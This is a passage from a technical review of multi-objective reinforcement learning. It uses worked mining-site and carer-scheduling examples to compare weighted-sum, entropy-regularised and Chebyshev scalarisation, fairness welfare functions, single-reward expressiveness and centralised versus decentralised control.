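The theorem concerns averages, so, as with the commuter's coin flip, it doesn't help an owner who needs some of each mineral from every run. Randomness can also be a problem in itself. Roijers and colleagues note that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and Grand-Clément writes that random policies are hard to explain to practitioners.

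All objectives must also share one transition function. Grand-Clément considers a decision-maker with several rival models of how the world responds to actions, who treats performance under each model as a separate objective. Every outcome on the front is still optimal for some weights, but reaching it may require a policy that remembers the past. Finding the best policy for equal weights on two models is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. The proof also relies on a single decision-maker, and dents can return when separate agents randomize independently.

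### Ties and the loss of control

Even where the theorem holds, a user may struggle to get a particular outcome. Suppose the mixed site yields (6, 6) instead of (4, 4). This point lies beyond the line between the other two sites, so maximizing a weighted sum can select it. Eleven evenly spaced weights give the following results.

| Weight on copper | Best site |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Zinc |
| 0.4 | Zinc and mixed tie |
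| 0.5 | Mixed |
| 0.6 | Mixed and copper tie |
| 0.7 to 1 | Copper |

An algorithm that always returns a deterministic policy will produce only three distinct policies from these eleven runs. The front contains infinitely many other outcomes, which lie on the edges between the corners. For example, splitting time equally between the copper site and the mixed site yields (8, 3). With a weight of 0.6 on copper this scores 6, which is the maximum, as the theorem requires. But both sites and every other mixture of them also score 6, so the reward gives no reason to choose (8, 3) over them. At a weight of 0.61 the copper site scores highest, and at 0.59 the mixed site does.

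Lu and colleagues gave this as a main reason why weighted-sum algorithms find so few of the policies they could find in theory. Almost all weights lead to corners. The exceptions are hard to locate, and a learner that finds one will return an arbitrary policy from those tied for the best weighted sum. Most algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which rules out nearly all of the front.

A user whose utility is the weighted sum loses nothing from this, because all tied outcomes are worth the same to them. Someone who wants (8, 3) for another reason can train the two corner policies and mix them afterwards. The corners must be neighbours, since mixing copper with zinc gives only (5, 5), which the mixed site dominates. Neighbours are easy to identify with two objectives by sorting the corners along the front, but with three or more, recovering the faces from a list of corners takes considerable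 extra work, as Li and colleagues point out.

Lu and colleagues' own remedy is to add a small bonus for randomness to every objective at each step. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over actions. This bends the flat edges outwards, so each choice of positive weights has exactly one best outcome, which moves gradually as the weights change. For a single choice among the three sites, the best policy picks each site with probability proportional to exp(score/α). With α = 1 and a weight of 0.6 on copper, it chooses the copper site 47% of the time, the mixed site 47% and the zinc site 6%, for an average yield of about (7.5, 3.4). The visits to the zinc site leave this outcome slightly inside the original front.

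A larger α makes training steadier but moves the outcome further from the front. Lu and colleagues tried four values of α on a simulated hopping robot, and final performance fell at the largest, 0.8. On four simulated robots, their algorithm achieved higher weighted returns than earlier weighted-sum methods, and its results varied much less from run to run than those of its closest rival. They tested only fairly balanced weights and measured the average weighted return, so the experiment provides evidence of more reliable training but little evidence of how much of the front the algorithm covers.

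### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) measures how far an outcome falls short of an ideal point. The ideal point z combines the best achievable value on each objective, and usually no policy can reach it. For the mining company it is (10, 10). The score of an outcome V is its largest weighted shortfall,

maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ),

and lower scores are better.

With the original sites, equal weights and no coin flips, the copper site falls short by 0 on copper and 10 on zinc, so its score is 5. The zinc site also scores 5. The mixed site yields (4, 4) and falls short by 6 on both minerals, so it has the lowest score, 3, and is the best choice. It remains the best choice for any weight on copper between 0.375 and 0.625. In the drawing, outcomes with the same Chebyshev score lie on an L-shaped line, whose corner can reach into a dent where a straight line can't.

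Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that Chebyshev scalarisation finds every Pareto-optimal policy as the weights range over all positive values, whether or not the user allows randomness. They also proved that there is always a set of weights that covers the whole front and in which each choice of weights determines a single outcome. Weighted sums lack this control on flat edges of the front.

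The next table compares the methods for the sites worth (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) when the company may randomise. Weights below 0.5 give mirror-image results.

| Weight on copper | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with entropy bonus, α = 1 | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (6, 6) | (5.6, 5.6) | (6, 6) |
| 0.6 | Tie from (6, 6) to (10, 0) | (7.5, 3.4) | (6.7, 5.0) |
| 0.7 | (10, 0) | (8.8, 1.7) | (7.4, 3.9) |
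| 0.8 | (10, 0) | (9.5, 0.7) | (8.2, 2.7) |
| 0.9 | (10, 0) | (9.8, 0.3) | (9.0, 1.4) |
| 1.0 | (10, 0) | (9.9, 0.1) | (10, 0) |

Chebyshev scalarisation gives eleven different outcomes for eleven weights, all exactly on the front. Its weights set the ratio between the two shortfalls, whereas those in a weighted sum set how much a unit of each objective is worth. A company that sells copper and zinc at prices of 0.7 and 0.3 would earn 7 at the copper site but only about 6.3 with the Chebyshev outcome, a loss of 9%. When the weights are real prices, the weighted sum is the right formula and is correct to jump to a corner.

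### What Chebyshev scalarisation costs

The Chebyshev score depends only on the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights, (6, 6) and (6, 7) have the same score because both fall short by 4 on copper, although the second outcome dominates the first. Roijers and colleagues describe a common fix, which breaks such ties by adding a tiny multiple of the total weighted shortfall. Qiu and colleagues analyse a smooth version of the formula that also gives the two outcomes different scores if all weights are positive.

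A more serious difficulty is that, with Chebyshev scalarisation as with other non-linear formulas, the scores of single steps don't add up to the score of the whole run. Suppose the ideal point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, and an undiscounted run earns rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The total is (3, 3), so the shortfall is zero. But an algorithm that applied the formula to each reward separately would record a weighted shortfall of 1.5 at each step, for a total of 3. MOMAland's LineariseReward wrapper therefore has no simple Chebyshev counterpart.

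Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the largest shortfall as a weighted sum of shortfalls in which an opponent chooses additional weights to make the result as bad as possible. Their algorithm repeatedly moves weight towards the objective that is furthest behind, improves a separate policy for each objective to estimate the ideal point, and improves the main policy on the current weighted sum. The method therefore still uses weighted sums, but the weights change during training. The number of runs it needs grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. A second version explores the environment once and can then compute a policy for any weights without new data. Both versions produce only stochastic policies. Qiu and colleagues leave open the problem of finding an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies, the case in which weighted sums do miss some outcomes.

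The guarantees weaken further with neural networks. The ideal point is usually unknown, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks, uses an estimate that it updates as training finds better values. A smooth Chebyshev formula gave the most reliable hypervolume of the scalarisations tested on its most strongly non-convex fronts. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) reports that fixed Chebyshev formulas often make training unstable. Its robot controller uses a sharp version of the formula when the objectives require similar changes to the policy, and a smoother one when they conflict.

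*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar trouble with other non-linear formulas in PPO, the single-agent form of the MAPPO algorithm. One variant replaced learned value estimates with the actual returns from each run, which varied so much that PPO's limit on the size of each policy change couldn't keep training stable. The theoretical guarantee also doesn't ensure good coverage in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that Chebyshev scalarisation with eleven weightings still missed part of the front in a small treasure-hunting task.

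### Do weighted sums miss trade-offs in language models?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, train language models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. They state that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", giving the supporting-line argument and citing Roijers and colleagues. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) instead keeps weighted sums, because Lu, Herman and Yu had proved that weighted sums can reach the whole front. The two positions are compatible if they concern different sets of policies.

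The first case is the set of all stochastic policies. A language model normally picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities it computes, so it is a stochastic policy. The polytope theorem applies to this set, so the front has no dents where a weighted sum could miss trade-offs. Training also often penalizes a language model for drifting from a reference model, and Jiang and colleagues show that this penalty has much the same effect as Lu, Herman and Yu's entropy bonus. If every objective includes the penalty, each choice of weights has exactly one best outcome, and every outcome on the front is best for some weights. The claim that weighted sums provably miss trade-offs is therefore false for this set of policies.

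The claim is true for deterministic policies, as the mining sites show, and it would apply to a language model that always outputs its most probable next word. But the dents are likely to be shallow if the model answers many different questions, because it can answer half of them briefly and the other half at length. Its average length and accuracy will then be close to those of a model that chooses at random between a short and a long answer for each question.

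For a single network, Lu, Wang and colleagues correctly argue that the relationship between parameters and objectives is highly non-linear and non-convex, but this doesn't imply a non-convex Pareto front. Suppose the mining company sets a dial to an angle θ, then visits the copper site with probability sin²θ and otherwise the zinc site. The relationship between dial and yield is curved, but the possible expected yields, (10 sin²θ, 10 cos²θ), still fill the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Similarly, the problem that Jiang and colleagues analyse is non-convex when described by policies but convex when described by occupancy measures.

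A network can create dents if it can't represent the necessary mixture. Many robot controllers output a central action and a spread around it. Such a controller can't choose at random between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, because a spread that covers both sides is centred on the obstacle. Training two networks and picking one at random before each run would fill the dent, but it would require storing both.

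Training may also stop before it reaches the best policy the network can represent. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that finding a Pareto-optimal solution is NP-hard in general when the problem is non-convex. Theorists therefore often settle for Pareto-stationary policies, where no small change to the parameters improves all objectives at once. Weighted sums share this problem with other methods. The Chebyshev method in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also aims for Pareto-stationary policies, and ordinary training on a single reward can get stuck in the same way.

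The results of Lu, Wang and colleagues also point to incomplete training. One of their methods keeps the ratios between the weights fixed but multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor that rises when the model's latest test results enlarge the hypervolume. They compared this method with fixed weights alone, using three training algorithms and three sets of weights. It had better averages on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons and mixed results in the other five. With one algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, for example, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% while the average answer shrank from 701 to 619 tokens (words or pieces of words).

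These gains are useful, but a dent can't explain them. When another policy beats the result of fixed positive weights on every objective, training with those weights has failed to maximize the weighted sum, as often happens in MOMAland's outer loop. Lu, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits better: some objectives are easy to learn and soon stop improving, but fixed weights still give them their full share of each update. To show a dent, an experiment would have to find an undominated outcome that scores below some other achievable outcome under every choice of weights.

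## Theory: fairness and other goals that no weighted sum expresses

The numbers in a reward vector can measure what different people receive, as well as amounts of things like copper and zinc. Suppose a controller plans a carer's week for two clients, Ana and Ben. Visiting only Ana gives her 10 hours of care and Ben none, or (10, 0). Visiting only Ben gives (0, 10). Visiting both gives (4, 4), because travel takes two hours. These numbers are the same as the yields of the three mining sites, so again no fixed weights make (4, 4) the best choice. The unweighted sum is 10 for visiting one client and 8 for visiting both.

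Siddique, Weng and Zimmer set out what a fair alternative to the sum would need in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They require three properties:

- Efficiency: no other achievable outcome Pareto dominates the chosen one.
- Impartiality: people with the same characteristics get the same treatment, so swapping their names changes nothing.
- Equity: the ranking of outcomes follows the Pigou-Dalton principle. Moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the amount moved is smaller than the gap between them.

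By the Pigou-Dalton principle, (6, 4) is better than (10, 0) because it moves four hours from Ana to Ben. The plain sum is 10 in both cases, so it ranks them equally. Unequal weights can even give the fairer split a lower score. With weights of 0.7 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben, the score falls from 7 to 5.4.

The principle does not settle whether (4, 4) is better than (10, 0), because sharing the carer also lowers the total by two hours. Someone has to decide how much of the total to give up for a more equal result.

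### Three welfare functions

A welfare function is a utility function whose inputs are the results of different people. Three are common in reinforcement learning:

- Max-min welfare is the result of the worst-off person.
- Nash welfare is the product of everyone's results.
- The generalised Gini function sorts the results from worst to best and then takes a weighted sum, with larger weights on the worse-off. The weights belong to positions in the ranking, so Ana's weight changes when she overtakes Ben.

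| Outcome | Sum | Max-min | Nash | Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| (6, 4) | 10 | 4 | 24 | 4.6 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

All three welfare functions rank (4, 4) above (10, 0), but the Gini function does so only when the worse-off person's weight is above 0.6. At 0.6 the two tie, and below that (10, 0) ranks higher.

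The generalised Gini function differs from the Gini index, which measures only inequality. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, compare costs of (1, 2) with costs of (3, 3) for two people. The second is better by the Gini index because the costs are equal, even though both people have higher costs.

Each welfare function has weaknesses. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that max-min welfare fails the strict forms of efficiency and equity. It gives (4, 4) and (4, 9) the same score, and the score does not change after a transfer that leaves the lowest utility the same. A common fix is to compare the second worst-off when the worst-off tie, and so on up the ranking. But this rule still ranks giving everyone 1 above giving one person 0 and everyone else 100, which Weng considers debatable.

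In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) argue for Nash welfare. They prove that, if every state offers at least four actions, it is the only measure (up to increasing transformations) that satisfies Pareto optimality, continuity, indifference to people's names and a fourth condition. This condition requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each person's value under one policy to their value under the other.

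The ratio condition makes units irrelevant. In hours, the plain sum is 10 for (0, 10) and 8 for (4, 4), so (0, 10) ranks higher. If the controller records Ana's care in minutes, (4, 4) ranks higher, by 244 to 10. The Nash ranking is the same in both cases. This is useful when nobody can say how an hour for Ana compares with an hour for Ben, but a designer who can make that comparison has less reason to accept the condition. Nash welfare also gives every outcome containing a zero the same score, so it ranks (10, 0) and (1, 0) equally.

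### What fairness costs

*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) describes a family of welfare functions with one parameter, α. At α = 0 the function is the plain sum, at α = 1 it ranks policies as Nash welfare does, and as α grows it approaches max-min welfare. The paper illustrates the family with two jobs that compete for one machine. Suppose the first job earns 10 for each hour on the machine and the second earns 2.

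| Goal | First job's share of time | Average rewards per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Nash | 50% | (5, 1) | 6 |
| Max-min | 17% | (1.7, 1.7) | 3.3 |

Maximizing max-min welfare makes the two jobs equal and reduces the total by two thirds. The Gini function with weights 0.7 and 0.3 keeps the full total but leaves the second job waiting forever. It avoids this only if the weight on the worse-off job exceeds 5/6. A welfare function that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle can therefore still produce a very unequal result when one person turns resources into reward much more efficiently than another.

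All divisions of the machine's time tie at weights of 1/6 and 5/6, so a weighted sum can reach the fair schedules but cannot select them. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) states more generally that weighted sums can reach every policy that is fair by the generalised Gini function. This result holds only if policies may randomise and the welfare function is applied to average returns. If the carer's controller must choose one of its three plans without randomising, the Gini function in the table above selects (4, 4), which no weighted sum selects.

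*FairDICE* (2025), which learns from recorded data, builds on the same connection. It behaves like a weighted sum whose weights it adjusts during training to raise welfare, so the designer chooses the welfare function and does not need to guess the weights.

### Why a fixed reward cannot pay for fairness

A standard reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no such function works. In the carer's terms, one hour is left in the week, and the controller can give it to Ana or Ben. Suppose Ana has already had 10 hours and Ben 2. With Gini weights of 0.7 on the smaller total and 0.3 on the larger, giving the hour to Ben scores 5.1 and giving it to Ana scores 4.7, so Ben should get it. If Ana has had 2 hours and Ben 10, Ana should get it. The state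 and the available actions are the same in both cases, but the best action depends on what each client has already received.

The controller can solve this by including the running totals in the state and using the change in welfare at each step as the reward. At (10, 2) the welfare is 4.4, and another hour adds 0.7 if it goes to Ben or 0.3 if it goes to Ana. Over the whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare. Ordinary algorithms can learn from this reward, but the task becomes larger. If each client's total can be any whole number from 0 to 100, every original state becomes 10,201 states.

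Applying the welfare function to each week's result separately is simpler, but, as with Chebyshev scalarisation, the weekly scores do not add up to the score of the whole run. If the carer alternates between a week with Ana and a week with Ben, the max-min score is 0 each week, compared with 4 if the carer visits both clients every week. But over two weeks, alternating gives the clients (10, 10) and visiting both every week gives them only (8, 8), so the weekly score favours the plan that is worse for both clients.

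Weekly scoring is right if Ben cannot go a week without care. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that a single task can involve several such periods at once. In their example, three employees with different skills share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Utility falls steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a 30-day month. The most skilled employee takes in about 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily level but adds up to 525 over a month of doing it every day. The next most skilled employee would take in 28, above the daily level, on any day they took over. A schedule based only on daily doses would therefore never rotate the task, whereas one based only on monthly doses would.

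### Fair on average or fair in every run

Suppose the controller flips a coin each week to decide whether the carer visits only Ana or only Ben. The average outcome is (5, 5), but each week's outcome is (10, 0) or (0, 10). As with other utility functions, it matters whether we average before or after computing welfare. The welfare of the average outcome measures whether people have equal prospects, which economists call ex-ante fairness. The average of each run's welfare measures how equal the results are within each run, which they call ex-post fairness.

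| Welfare function | Always (4, 4) | Coin flip, welfare of the average | Coin flip, average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Nash | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

All three functions favour the coin flip by the first measure and sharing by the second.

Hall and colleagues also ask whether fairness should hold at each stage or over the whole sequence. In their example, a controller assigns a task twice. Each time, one agent can do it alone at a cost of 10, or two agents can split it at a cost of 8 each. The goal is to keep the largest cost small. These are the results for three of their policies, where lower numbers are better:

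| Policy | Totals, averaged over runs first | Totals in each run, then averaged | Each stage, averaged over runs first | Each stage in each run, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Flip a coin each time | 10 | 15 | 10 | 20 |

Taking turns does as well as the coin flip on average totals, and it is fairer within each run because, with coin flips, the same agent can lose both times. If a task repeats and people can wait, taking turns is a better way to achieve fairness than leaving the outcome to chance.

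Most of the papers on fair reinforcement learning discussed here use the welfare of the average. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer; Mandal and Gan; and Ju and colleagues all use it, as does *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *When to Ask a Question* (2026), on generative AI tools that can ask their users questions, instead measures welfare over realised outcomes. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) supports either, depending on whether a policy runs once or many times.

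Siddique, Li and colleagues argue that only the welfare of the average can properly guarantee fairness. But the running-total method they use maximises average welfare, as their theorem states. For a concave function such as the Gini function, average welfare is never higher than the welfare of the average, so the method still raises a lower bound on the stated goal. However, it would not choose the coin flip over (4, 4), even though the coin flip scores higher on the stated goal.

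The choice also affects whether a policy needs memory. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer proved that a policy that randomises and looks only at the current state can always maximise the welfare of the average. The example of the spare hour therefore applies to average welfare. Learning is still harder than with a plain sum, because a plan that is fair from the start may no longer look best when judged from a later state. Ju and colleagues optimise over occupancy measures instead of working state by state. This makes the problem convex, so it can be solved efficiently if the model of the task is known.

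### When maximising the sum is already fair

A plain sum may be enough when the participants are interchangeable. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) study a platform that allocates shared resources among many participants, such as taxi drivers. They assume that the participants have the same dynamics and rewards and that the problem is symmetric between them. The welfare function must be concave, must not depend on which participant gets which reward, must never fall when someone gains, and must equal c when everyone gets c. Under these conditions, they prove that a designer can maximise the platform's reward plus the average participant's reward, provided the policy treats all participants alike.

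The carer example shows why. Visiting only one client gives the largest total. If the controller picks that client at random, each client averages 5 hours, which is more than the 4 each gets from sharing. For a given total, no split scores higher than an equal one under a concave function that ignores names, so no other plan can do better. The result does not cover the two jobs on one machine, because they earn different rewards. It also concerns the welfare of the average, so it does not help a client who loses the draw and needs care that week.

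### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a defence of weighted sums that does not require people to be alike. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem for reinforcement learning. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has four premises:

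- Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The person ranks all lotteries consistently, and small changes in probability do not cause jumps in the ranking. The ranking also satisfies independence: if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.
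- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

It follows that the group's value for any lottery is a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' values, with the same weights in every situation. The premises do not determine the weights, which can be negative. A stronger condition makes the weights positive. It requires the group to side with anyone who has a preference when nobody objects.

In the carer example, let the hours measure each client's utility, and suppose the group considers (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good. By independence, a coin flip between them is as good as either. Ana and Ben each value the coin flip at 5, the same as a certain (5, 5), so the group must be indifferent between the coin flip and (5, 5). Therefore (5, 5) is no better than (10, 0), and anyone who thinks it is better has to reject at least one premise.

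Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, though, and hours of care may be a poor measure of utility. If each client's utility is the square root of their hours, (10, 0) gives a total utility of about 3.2 and (4, 4) gives 4. The sum then favours sharing because the first hours of care do the most good, without any separate concern for equality. A fixed reward for each hour still cannot add up to the square root of the weekly total. The theorem therefore supports a weighted sum of rewards only when each person's return already measures their utility.

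### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose one plan gives Ana all the care for certain, and another flips a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets it. With equal weights, both plans have a weighted sum of 10. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. In his view, independence is a reasonable rule for one person's choices but not for a society's. The coin flip is also better when measured by the welfare of the average, since max-min welfare rises from 0 to 5.

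One utilitarian reply is that the description of the outcomes is incomplete. If Ben suffers from having been passed over without a chance, his utility should include that suffering, and the sum will then count it. This defends the theorem, but the designer then needs a reward that depends on how the decision was made as well as on who received care.

Another reply is that a preference for the coin flip undermines itself. Once the coin has landed in Ana's favour, the controller faces the certain (10, 0) that the flip was meant to avoid, and it seems to have the same reason to flip again. A defender of Diamond can answer that Ben has now had his chance. The controller can act on that answer only if it remembers the flip, so the disagreement is partly about whether the past should count. Pitis acknowledges that people debate both independence and the related requirement that plans made today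 for tomorrow match tomorrow's preferences, and he points out that the standard model of reinforcement learning assumes more than either.

### Is one reward enough?

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a reward can account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. The reward is a single number, which they thought could represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

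Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. They give several further arguments:

- Weighted sums miss outcomes in the dents of a Pareto front.
- No single number can represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic one, in which any gain on the first objective outweighs every gain on the second.
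- An agent that sees only a total cannot quickly adapt when priorities change, because it has not learned what contributed to the total.
- Animals have separate drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, which work on different timescales.

The argument about dents in the Pareto front is much weaker when policies can randomise. The argument about adaptation does not depend on the front's shape, but it is a reason to record objectives separately and does not rule out weighting them when the agent acts. The evidence from animals supports both sides. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises a single objective, reproductive fitness, so a process with one objective has produced creatures with many. That fits the claim that intelligence can emerge from a single reward, but it does not show that a designer can express any desired goal as a single reward.

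*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which goals can be expressed by a single Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. The result covers goals that rank policies by their average returns on each objective, with the states, actions, transition function, starting distribution and discount factor held fixed. If a single Markovian reward ranks all policies the same way as such a goal, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

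In the carer example, the coin flip shows that no single reward can express max-min welfare. Visiting only Ana and visiting only Ben both have a max-min welfare of 0, so a single reward would have to give them the same value. It would also have to give that value to a coin flip between them, because expected reward averages over the flip. But the coin flip has a max-min welfare of 5, so it should rank higher. The only tasks where a single reward can express max-min welfare are those in which the same objective has the lowest return under every policy, so the others never matter.

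Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion, with similar exceptions, for lexicographic goals, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum. They suggest that max-min welfare is inexpressible because the best policy may need to remember past rewards. However, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer's result shows that memory is unnecessary for the averages in Skalse and Abate's theorem, where the obstacle is how the goal ranks mixtures of policies.

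Whether a reward can express a goal depends largely on whether it must rank all policies correctly. If it only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a reward exists for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. It gives 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. This is of little use to a designer who does not yet know the policy. With finitely many states and actions, a weighted sum can also make a lexicographically best policy optimal if the weight on the first objective is large enough. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training in complex tasks rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward must also compare imperfect policies correctly.

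They also dispute the claim about risk. A risk-averse person may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. No Markovian reward can therefore have a return equal to the logarithm of another's. The proof includes sequences that may never occur in a given task, and Skalse and Abate note that there are exceptions in tasks where no state can be reached in two ways. The result also does not apply to rewards that may depend on running totals, so Silver and colleagues' claim holds if the state includes enough of the past.

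Another kind of goal concerns what an agent could do, such as Skalse and Abate's example of always remaining able to return to the starting state. In a known environment, a designer can penalise the states from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward function expresses this goal in every environment, because those states differ between environments.

### Objectives with different discount rates

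Even when a weighted sum is the right way to combine values, adding rewards can fail if the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted values gives the following totals.

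| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and again prefers to play that day and work from the next. So it plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proved that this is a general problem. He requires the individual and the combined preferences to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and to be dynamically consistent, meaning that the ranking of tomorrow's options is the same today as it will be tomorrow. The combined preferences must also be indifferent between two options whenever all the individual preferences are, give every objective some influence, and exist for any set of individual preferences, including those with different discount factors. No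 rule meets all these conditions if there are at least three policies of which none is a mixture of the other two. With equal discount factors, a weighted sum of Markovian rewards works, and Pitis presents this as a justification for the usual practice.

He solves this by letting the weights change over time. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, then after a day of play the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The method adds only one number per objective to the state.

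It also gives the first day's preferences control over all later days. That may suit one person who wants to stop procrastinating, but it is harder to defend when the later days belong to other people. Pitis therefore proposes a compromise that gradually moves the weights back towards current preferences but gives up some of the consistency the method was meant to provide.

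## Theory: what a single controller gains and what it assumes

If the agents share a team reward, an ideal controller that sees every observation can copy whatever separate agents would do, so its performance is an upper limit on theirs. Combining objectives into a weighted sum, however, can miss outcomes that a user wants.

### Copying separate agents

The argument has four steps.

1. Take any joint policy for separate agents, in which each agent acts on its own history of observations and actions.
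2. The controller sees all observations and remembers all actions, so it can reconstruct each agent's history.
3. At every step, the controller applies each agent's policy to that agent's history and draws the actions independently.
4. The joint action then has the same probabilities as it had with separate agents, and so do the next state and the next observations. Repeating this from step to step gives whole runs the same probabilities.

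The controller therefore gets the same average return on each objective as the separate agents, and the same utility under either way of averaging. This works for any joint policy, so the controller can achieve every outcome that separate agents can. Its best outcome is at least as good as theirs, although a learning algorithm may fail to find it.

If every agent sees the full state, separate agents can perform as well as a single controller. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that some deterministic joint policy is then optimal. Each agent could memorise its own part of that policy, but all the agents must use the same one. Suppose two agents each send a 0 or a 1 and score 1 if the symbols match. "Always 0" and "always 1" are equally good conventions. If two training runs settle on different ones, each run achieves a perfect score, but an agent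 from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0. A single controller avoids this problem because it chooses both symbols.

### What pooled observations are worth

The gap can be much larger when agents see different things. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers and a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a negative score p if they choose different doors.

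A controller that sees both signals never splits the rescuers. Both signals are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, and these cases contribute 6.4 − 0.4 = 6 to the score. In the remaining 32% the signals conflict, and sending both rescuers to the same door scores 0 on average, so the controller scores 6 for any p. Rescuers who each follow their own signal split up in that 32%, so they score 6 + 0.32p.

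| Score for splitting up | One controller | Each follows own signal | Both always enter the left door |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 5.36 | 0 |
| −20 | 6 | −0.4 | 0 |

If p is below −18.75, separate rescuers do best by ignoring their signals. The signals are equally accurate in both rows, so the value of pooling here comes from the penalty for a mismatch.

### Three assumptions

The copying argument makes three assumptions, and a real task may violate any of them.

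- The controller has all observations at every step. A controller that receives an observation one step late can't copy an agent that reacts to it at once. Sharing observations only during training, as with the nine traffic lights in Athens, doesn't meet this condition either. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, mention two robots that push a box together, for which time spent communicating may be time lost for pushing.
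- The controller decides every action. A city can control all its traffic lights but not the drivers, who may respond to a new signal plan by taking other routes.
- The agents have one common goal. If each has its own reward, "at least as well" has no single meaning, because a plan can be better for one agent and worse for another.

Garrido-Merchán argues that when all three conditions hold, engineers who choose a multi-agent method are solving a harder problem than the one they have. The remaining difficulty is the number of joint actions.

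### How joint actions multiply

If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, five have 3,125 and ten have 9,765,625. A network with one output per joint action would need nearly ten million outputs for ten agents.

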